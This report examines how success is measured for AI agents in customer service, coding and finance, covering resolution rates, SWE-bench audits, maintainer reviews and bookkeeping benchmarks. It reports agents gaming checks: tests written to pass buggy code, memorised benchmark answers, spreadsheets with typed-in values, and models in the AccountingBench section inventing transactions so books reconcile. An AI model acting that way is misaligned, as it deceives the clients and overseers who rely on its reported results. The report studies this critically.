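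Intercom announced at an event in May 2025 that it would no longer charge when an employee replied after Fin, but then withdrew the statement as a mistake, as its staff explain in bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The same thread reports a small audit of one company's support tickets. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 tickets and marked 16 (40%) as resolved. An employee read those 16 and judged that Fin had failed to solve nine, which leaves seven out of 40, or 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). Forty tickets from one company with unusually difficult problems can't show how often Fin is wrong elsewhere, but any buyer can easily repeat the audit.

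*Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, a commentary for Salesforce's clients, advises them to get the definition of a resolution in writing and to ask who decides whether a conversation meets it. Zendesk's own system runs the check that determines how much of the allowance a client has used. Zendesk gives up some income whenever a conversation fails the check, so the check is better for buyers than billing for every conversation in which the customer stops replying. Buyers still can't tell how many unresolved conversations pass the check without reading a sample of them.

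### What field experiments have found

The best recent evidence comes from experiments that measured both how conversations ended and whether customers came back. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new agent that answers questions about T-Tech's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to the new agent or its existing scripted bot. Each system handled more than 17,500 conversations.

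| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction rating, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| At least one error, according to expert reviewers | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The researchers call the first row automation, which is another name for containment, and they warn that a closed conversation may not have been resolved. Automation rose by 17.5 percentage points, while repeat contact within five days fell by only 2.9 points. The difference in ratings was too small to distinguish from chance, and only about one customer in ten gave a rating.

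If the 80.8% closed without a human and the 39.8% with a repeat contact refer to the same set of conversations, between 41% and 60% of the new agent's conversations closed without a human and had no repeat contact within five days. The lower figure assumes that every customer who came back had been in a closed conversation (80.8 − 39.8), and the upper figure assumes that as few of them as possible had been in one (100 − 39.8). Some of those customers may have returned about something else, so this range isn't a resolution rate.

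The new agent's advantage also depended on the window. It was 5.2 points at 48 hours but 2.9 at five days, because more of its customers than the old agent's came back in between.

Containment also overstated the work saved. The share of conversations that reached staff fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but average staff time across all conversations fell by only 34%. That works out to about 299 seconds of staff time for each conversation that reached staff with the old bot, and 376 with the new agent. The new agent probably took over the easier cases and left the harder ones to staff.

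The expert review is better evidence that the new agent was an improvement. Reviewers who didn't know which system had produced a conversation found errors in far fewer of the new agent's conversations. Much of the drop came from actions irrelevant to what the customer needed, which fell from 17.1% of interactions to 1.5%. But the agent could only look up information, not change accounts, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that issue refunds.

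Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an agent that could carry out service tasks on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group handled every chat itself. The other supervised the agent in chats with standard problems, took over when necessary, and handled the remaining chats as before.

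Across all 680,676 chats in the study, 43% of customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. Human workers handled more than 98% of those chats without the agent. High recontact rates therefore also occur with human staff, so a company that judges its agent by recontact has to compare the agent's rate with that of staff who handle similar problems.

In chats about standard problems, giving workers the agent lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points out of 5. Recontact rose by an estimated 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The increase was statistically significant when the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, so the study doesn't rule out some harm.

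The agent completed 35% of its chats alone, and a human took over the rest. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats to a similar one that a human had handled from start to finish:

| How the agent's chat went | Share of its chats | Change in recontact | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| System called a human because the problem was too hard | 44% | No clear change | No clear change |
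| Worker chose to take over | 12% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| System called a human because the customer was upset | 9% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long as the matched human chats. Customers came back no more often but gave much lower ratings. The researchers suggest that people disliked the agent's style of communication, not its solutions. That is plausible, but these results are less reliable than the main experiment's because chats weren't assigned at random. The agent's chats were probably easier in ways that the matching didn't capture. If so, equal recontact rates would make the agent look better than it was.

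The last row is relevant to any rule for detecting frustration. By the time the system detected that a customer was upset, the conversation had usually gone on for a while. The workers who took over wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other escalations. Escalating at that point removes the conversation from the resolution rate but doesn't repair the customer's experience.

Both experiments measured agents that companies could since have replaced, and Alibaba's agent dates from 2024. Newer agents may solve more problems, but they won't necessarily eliminate the gap between closing a conversation and solving a problem, because that gap depends on the counting rule as well as the model.

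### Klarna's change of course

The best-known deployment, at the payments company Klarna, supplied less evidence of resolution. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the company's total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes, according to Customer Experience Dive. These figures measure volume and speed, and a chat that ended quickly because the customer gave up would improve both.

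Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues. This is closer to an outcome, but its meaning depends on how long Klarna waited for customers to return and whether it counted those who returned through another channel. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other changes at the company could explain part of the drop.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began to recruit freelance customer service staff. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* took the change as a hint that the early results were less impressive than they had seemed.

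Klarna kept the agent and still described itself as "AI-first". In 2025 the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as before the company decided that its service wasn't good enough. Klarna therefore could not have detected the problem from that number alone.

Salesforce reports a similar kind of figure for its own help site, where its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. It doesn't give a recontact rate alongside the 70%.

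### What customers report

Large surveys can include people who appear in a company's logs only as silent. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The survey covered 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, according to Customer Experience Dive. Customer Experience Dive's *Consumers prefer talking to people in customer service* reports that 46% of the more than 4,700 consumers YouGov surveyed in North America and the UK said AI customer service rarely or never leads to a successful outcome.

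Neither percentage measures how often conversations fail. People answered from memory about AI service in general, which may include old scripted bots, and a bad experience is easier to remember than a quick answer about delivery times. Qualtrics sells software for measuring customer experience, and Pegasystems, which commissioned the YouGov survey, sells customer service software. "No benefit" is also stricter than "not resolved", since a customer can get some help from an AI agent and still need to call.

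## Coding agents: passing tests, merged changes and code that lasts

Code stays in use after an agent writes it, unlike a customer service chat, which ends when the customer leaves. Other people can test, read and change the code later, so organisations that deploy coding agents can measure success at several stages.

Suppose the double charge came from a bug in the shop's checkout that makes it take payment again if a customer presses "Pay" twice. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, and the agent writes code that disables the button after the first press. It submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review and discuss. If the developers approve it, they merge it, which makes it part of the shared codebase.

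However, the checkout also takes payment twice when a slow connection makes the customer's browser resend the request. The agent's change doesn't prevent that.

| Point at which the shop could declare success | Evidence | Does the incomplete fix count? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | A test presses the button twice and finds one charge | Yes |
| A reviewer accepts the change | A colleague reads the code | Yes, unless the colleague thinks of resent requests |
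| The developers merge it | The change is in the shared codebase | Yes |
| The code survives | The new lines are still there a month later | Yes, unless someone has rewritten them |
| The problem stays fixed | The payment records show no new double charges | No |

Customers need the problem to stay fixed, but that takes the longest to check, and most published figures stop at an earlier point.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

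Developers test code with small programs that run it and compare the results with the expected ones, much as a state check compares databases. The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench, relies entirely on such tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The designers take a resolved issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the pull request that resolved it.
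2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
3. After the agent has changed the code, a program runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and should now pass. The other set passed on the old code and should still pass.
4. The agent solves the problem only if every test in both sets passes.

For the checkout bug, the test that presses the button twice has to start passing, and a test that makes an ordinary purchase has to keep passing. Without the second test, an agent could pass by turning off payments.

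The tests usually come from the pull request in which a person fixed the problem, so their author wrote them to check that fix. They may cover too little to catch a wrong fix, as with the resent payment request, or they may depend on details missing from the issue, so that a correct fix fails.

Outside benchmarks, agents often write the tests as well as the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which tests written by language models frequently checked what the code already did instead of what it should do. For example, if a bug charges customers twice at checkout, such a test checks for two charges and passes. A team that counts these passing tests as success is relying on the agent to check its own work.

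### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The best score later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

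- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific details of the code. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One pull request had fixed three separate issues, but the agent received the description of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.
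- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so an agent at 80.9% had little room to improve by writing better code.

Memorized training data can also raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. A company's private code is much less likely to be in a model's training data, so a score that depends on memorization is weak evidence of how well the agent will work on that code.

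OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review that used AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249.

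This audit also found tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass them. In 9.4% of all the tasks, engineers most often chose low test coverage as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many such cases because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the top model, at 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. The model may also have guessed or memorized what the hidden tests required.

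### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's results with the judgments of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and either accepted each one or requested revisions, as they would in their normal work. METR didn't tell them whether a model or a person had written each change.

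The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each change in the main analysis had already passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR used this as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

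adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores needed no adjustment, because every human-written change passed the tests.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and unadjusted acceptance was 34.9 points below it. We can estimate the average rates from these gaps. The adjustment divides the unadjusted acceptance rate, m, by 0.68, so m ÷ 0.68 − m is 10.7 points, which makes m about 23%. The models therefore passed the tests about 58% of the time, and their adjusted acceptance was about 33%. METR summarizes its results by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass.

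The 68% baseline comes from 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. Chance in the baseline alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes from years before, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

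#### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were false passes, which either didn't fix the reported problem or fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but had poor code quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. The user who reported the bug would be satisfied with such a change, but the maintainers would have to work with the code for years.

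The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which it hadn't fixed the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passes had poor code quality, so acceptance barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

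Maintainers' fussiness about small details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR tried a more lenient rule that counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human changes reached roughly that level. Under this rule, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

Standards differed between projects, though. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a company can't simply subtract 24 points from a benchmark score to predict how its own reviewers will react.

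#### How far the result goes

METR says the study doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

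METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, an assumption that matters more in light of OpenAI's audit. Maintainers looked at 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. OpenAI found far more tests that failed correct code, but it had chosen problems that o3 often failed, while METR's 31 changes were a small, non-random sample. If the tests wrongly failed more changes than METR allowed for, the gap it reported is too large.

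METR also found some signs that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so current agents may produce changes that maintainers accept much more often.

### Work without a test suite

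More recent evidence suggests that models still do better when a program can check the answer. In a study for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some that people had to judge (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

In one case, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

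OpenAI has estimated how often its own researchers' coding agents complete tasks without human help, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

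Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure only improvement in the agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of them, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers instead assigned harder tasks.

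### Acceptance and merge rates in production

Teams have long judged tools that suggest code as a developer types by their suggestion acceptance rate:

suggestion acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions, and developers accept 300 but delete or rewrite 150 of those within the hour. The acceptance rate is 30%, but only 15% of the suggestions remain as the tool wrote them. The acceptance rate would rise if the tool showed only short, obvious suggestions. A company that trained its agent on whether developers accept its suggestions would reward code that looks right at a glance.

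An agent that works alone for an hour and submits a finished change doesn't fit this measure. For such agents, teams use the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merge. It reflects a real decision about real code, but comparisons between agents and people can go badly wrong. Here is a hypothetical example with two projects, one of which merges almost everything:

| Project | Merged, written by people | Merged, written by agents |
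|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Strict | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Both | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

Coding agents can have a lower merge rate than humans in each project but a higher one overall if they submit most of their work to lenient projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) warns that overall merge rates hide such differences. It covers infrastructure code, the files that specify how a program should set up servers and networks. Within the same projects, maintainers merged pull requests with a disclosed AI agent less often than human ones for nearly every type of change.

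That wasn't true when developers had used an agent without disclosing it. Maintainers may check work more closely when they know an agent wrote it, or developers may supervise the agent less closely when it submits under its own name. With some tools, maintainers also merged agent-written changes more often when a developer submitted them than when the agent did. If developers discarded bad changes before submitting the rest, the merge rate excludes those failures.

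Easier tasks raise the merge rate, as they do any success rate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reviews earlier research in which agents' pull requests were smaller and more localised than people's. Such pull requests are probably easier to approve.

Merge rates also count some good work as failure. In one of the studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues review, only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Developers sometimes close a sound pull request because another has already solved the issue.

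#### Merged, but who read it?

A merge is stronger evidence if someone has examined the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| Only by AI agents | 7,625 | 23% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
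| Only by people | 1,316 | 4% |

People left a recorded review on about 16% of the pull requests. Of the human comments, 28% gave the agent instructions rather than assessing the code. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so the share that someone examined is probably higher than 16%. The counts include pull requests that nobody merged, and they don't show how many changes were merged unread.

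When people do review agents' code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. Merge rates count a change that took an afternoon to review the same as one that took ten minutes.

### What happens after the merge

Code survival is the share of added lines that are still in the codebase after a set period. If an agent adds 200 lines and 170 remain after 90 days, survival is 85%. A revert, which undoes a merged change completely, is a stricter failure signal. It usually means something went wrong, but a team that repairs faulty changes instead of undoing them will have a revert rate of zero.

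How long code survives can understate or overstate its quality. Developers may replace good code because the product has changed, and bad code may last because nobody uses it or wants to touch it. In research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues summarise, developers modified agents' code less often than people's, but a larger share of the modifications corrected mistakes. A comparison based only on survival would favour the agents' code and miss the higher share of corrections.

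Their own study looks for those corrections directly. It compares merged pull requests by five coding agents with human ones, in open-source projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it was labelled as a fix, the developers merged it within 30 days, and it changed at least one of the same files, not counting files that change in nearly every pull request.

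Many candidates were unrelated to the earlier change, so two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A candidate counted as a verified fix only if it repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the model's verified fixes in it were correct.

Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had a verified one. A dashboard that counted any later fix to the same file as a failure would show about five times as many failures as one that counted only verified fixes.

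The comparison with people covers only the shorter period for which data on both were available. Developers had to fix 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is small in absolute terms, since more than 95% of merges in both groups had no verified fix.

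Something other than quality may explain part of the difference. The comparison is within projects, but it doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of each change. Of the verified fixes to agents' merged changes, 69.6% came from the agent that wrote the original change. An agent can open a second pull request in minutes, so developers may merge a rough version and have the agent finish it afterwards, whereas a person would have finished it before the merge.

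Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a company could get an early signal by tracking fixes for seven days. It would have to track them for much longer to catch a bug that appears only in the Christmas rush. All the pull requests are from late 2024 to mid-2025, and today's agents may have a different fix rate.

All of these measures could miss the resent payment requests. If no customer complains, no developer writes a fix, and the incomplete change counts as code that lasted. The shop could find the problem by counting duplicate payments in its records for several weeks before and after the merge. Few bugs leave such clear traces, but when one does, counting them gives better evidence of success than checking whether the code lasted.

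### Reported and measured speed

Developers have badly misjudged how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to Dubach's blog post on AI coding tools, tasks with AI took 19% longer, but the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

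It is hard for people to judge whether an agent saves them time, because they do each task only once, with or without the agent, and have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an agent may also feel shorter than spending the same amount of time typing.

The 19% is now a historical result. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks:

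| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer estimates point towards a saving, but neither rules out zero. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

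Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save eight hours on three of them and nothing on the other seven, so the true saving is 24 hours out of 100, or 24%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and if they dropped the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

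Researchers can get round the reluctance by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't choose an easier task, and a computer could measure the result. But the pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

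The research group Epoch AI uses three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer, working without AI, would need to reproduce each merged pull request in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, individual contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This measures how much code people merge, in hours of human effort, but the hours are the models' estimates, and a large change isn't necessarily useful.

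The measured time saving also depends on when measurement ends. Suppose the checkout fix, including the case of the resent request, would take a developer five hours by hand and one hour with the agent. The saving is four hours when the agent's tests pass. If a colleague spends an extra hour on the review, it falls to three. If the shop later needs four hours to find and repair the remaining double charges, using the agent has taken an hour longer than doing the work by hand, not counting time spent on refunds.

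## Finance agents: correct answers, balanced books and customer outcomes

Finance agents do several kinds of work, and success means something different in each.

| Work | Common measure | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst research | Share of rubric points earned | Figures that are safe to act on |
| Bookkeeping and payments | Accounts that agree with the bank, items processed without a human | Books that describe what really happened |
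| Assistants for bank customers | Usage and containment | The help the bank owes them |
| Investing | Return | A better return for the risk than a cheap alternative would give |

A grader can check a research answer within minutes, but it can take years to tell whether an investment agent has any skill.

### Research answers

Research agents answer questions about companies, usually from the reports they file with regulators. Benchmarks grade these answers against a reference figure that experts worked out, a rubric covering the steps and supporting facts, or both.

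The company Vals AI runs one of the main tests of this kind. Its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists scores for version 2.1 as of 19 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes how the previous version worked:

1. Each question comes with a set of weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless.
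2. The agent has two hours and six tools, including a search of company filings, a calculator and share-price history.
3. A jury of three language models grades the answer.
4. The dealbreakers act as gates, so an answer that fails any of them scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted average of the checks.

Vals AI also reports a stricter all-pass score, which gives credit only if the answer passes every check. The best scores on version 2 were 65.4% with partial credit and 55.8% under the all-pass rule.

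One sample question is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. Insurers must pay a rebate if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In 2020 Centene had $86.3 billion in medical costs and $100.1 billion in premiums, a ratio of 86.2%. For the company as a whole, that is just above the higher minimum, so 2020 was the closer year but no rebate was due.

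Centene's accounts also show a larger revenue figure, $103.8 billion, which includes fees for services. An agent that divides by this number gets 83.1% and could wrongly conclude that Centene owed a rebate, even though its arithmetic was correct. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) found that the best models often make this kind of error in longer tasks too, calculating correctly from the wrong inputs.

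Scores vary widely by type of question. On version 2, the top score was 84.8% for analysing earnings but only 34.5% for building financial models. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for a firm that mainly needs financial models.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 53.5% to 65.4%. Most of the rise probably comes from changes to the test, since the models have the same names in both tables. Comparing October scores with November scores would therefore probably overstate the agents' progress.

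A rubric score and the share of correct answers also measure different things. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) built BigFinanceBench, a set of 928 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric for the derivation. They argue that an analyst can rely on an answer only if a colleague can check which source, period and accounting definition it used. The benchmark grades the derivation and the final answer separately (AllMind, *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, 2026). The derivation score is more useful to an analyst who will check and repair the working, while the share of correct final answers is more useful to one who will copy the answer into a report.

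### Finished work for a banker

Junior investment bankers produce spreadsheets, slide decks and memos that must be consistent with each other. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks, created with 502 current and former bankers. A task takes a banker five hours on average and up to 21. The agent receives a request, a folder of documents and access to market data, and another AI agent grades the resulting files against about 150 criteria. Critical criteria count ten times as much as "nice to have" ones.

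GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested, but how well it did depends on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of criteria met | A little over half |
| Output acceptable on one run | 16% of tasks |
| Output acceptable on all three runs | 13% of tasks |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% of tasks |
| Rated "sendable as-is" by bankers | 0% |

To define "acceptable", the researchers had bankers rate a sample of outputs from 1 to 5. They counted a 4 ("needs light edits") or a 5 as acceptable, then found the rubric score that best separated these outputs from the rest. The bankers had also checked that failing any one critical criterion would make the work unfit for a client. Since only 2% of outputs met all of these criteria, most of the acceptable 16% must have had at least one such fault. A banker could probably fix an "acceptable" output quickly, but only if they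 found the fault.

Some faults are hard to find. Claude Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked good, but most of the key values were typed in instead of calculated by formulas, so the valuation would stay the same if a senior banker changed the assumed growth rate. In another case, an agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to a company's revenue. One slide deck gave a company's annual revenue as $189.5 billion on one page and $201.0 billion on the next.

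The automated grader matched human bankers on 88.2% of criteria, and the bankers matched each other on 84.6%, so grading errors are unlikely to explain such low scores. But the models date from April 2026 or earlier. In November, Sonwalkar tested newer ones on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking, which take a professional an average of 27 hours each. GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four set-ups were too close to rank. These tasks were more than five times as long as BankerToolBench's, so GPT-5.4's similar score on that benchmark doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving.

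A score like 57.6% is hard to judge without knowing what a professional would get. *FinProBench* (2026) graded professionals' work with the same rubrics as the agents' work, and the professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100. Three agents came close, at about 70, and with only 20 tasks the difference could easily be chance. AllMind cites a different benchmark, of complete research reports, on which analysts had a clearer lead, at 2.84 to 2.31 on a four-point scale.

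### Bookkeeping: reconciled and untouched

Bookkeeping agents record what a company earns, spends, owns and owes. At the end of each month, someone closes the books by completing the records and checking them against outside evidence. The main check is reconciliation, which means confirming that the records agree with another source, such as the bank statement. If the books show $40,000 in the account and the bank shows $39,100, the bookkeeper has to find the cause of the $900 difference.

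The usual measure of automation is the straight-through processing rate, the share of items that go from start to finish without a human touching them:

straight-through rate = items processed with no human involved ÷ all items

Like containment in customer service, the straight-through rate doesn't show whether the result was right. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices, processes 900 without help and sends the 100 it is least sure about to staff. It makes mistakes in 27 of the 900. The straight-through rate is 90%, but the agent processed only 87.3% of the invoices correctly without help.

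The company then tells the agent to ask for help less often. The agent now processes 950 invoices alone and makes mistakes in 38. The straight-through rate has risen to 95%, and the error rate among untouched invoices only from 3% to 4%. But the 50 extra invoices brought 11 extra mistakes, an error rate of 22%. Before relaxing the threshold, a company should check the error rate on the invoices it would newly automate, because the overall rate includes hundreds of easy ones.

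#### How two wrong entries can reconcile

Suppose a shop invoices a customer for $900 in March and records the sale. It also receives a supplier's bill for $300 and records the expense. In April the customer pays and the shop pays the supplier. The agent finds both payments on the bank statement but doesn't match them to the March records.

| April payment | Bank statement | Agent's entry | Correct entry |
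|---|---|---|---|
| From the customer | +$900 | +$900, a new sale | +$900, payment of the March invoice |
| To the supplier | −$300 | −$300, a new expense | −$300, payment of the March bill |
| Change in cash | +$600 | +$600 | +$600 |

Both entries are wrong, but each line and the total match the bank's records, so a program that compares dates and amounts would pass the month. The shop has counted the sale and the expense twice, so its books overstate profit by $600. They also show that the customer still owes $900 and that the shop still owes the supplier $300.

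The mistake may become apparent when the shop chases the customer for money they have already paid. The shop could also pay the supplier again. Comparing the list of unpaid invoices with customers' and suppliers' records would prevent this, but reconciling the bank account can't.

#### AccountingBench and newer tests

In 2025 Penrose, a New York AI company, published AccountingBench, which tested whether models could close the books of a real business. The test used one year of financial data, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The business sold software by subscription, according to the accounting firm GMA CPA, and the books had to match the bank statements, the amounts customers owed and the amounts the company owed its vendors.

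The models closed the books one month at a time, and each month started from the balances they had produced for the month before. Penrose found that the strongest models were more than 95% accurate in the early months but fell below 85% by the end of the year, because they hadn't corrected old mistakes and kept adding new ones. When an account didn't match the bank's records, some models made up the difference with unrelated or invented transactions. Others got stuck or gave up before finishing a month.

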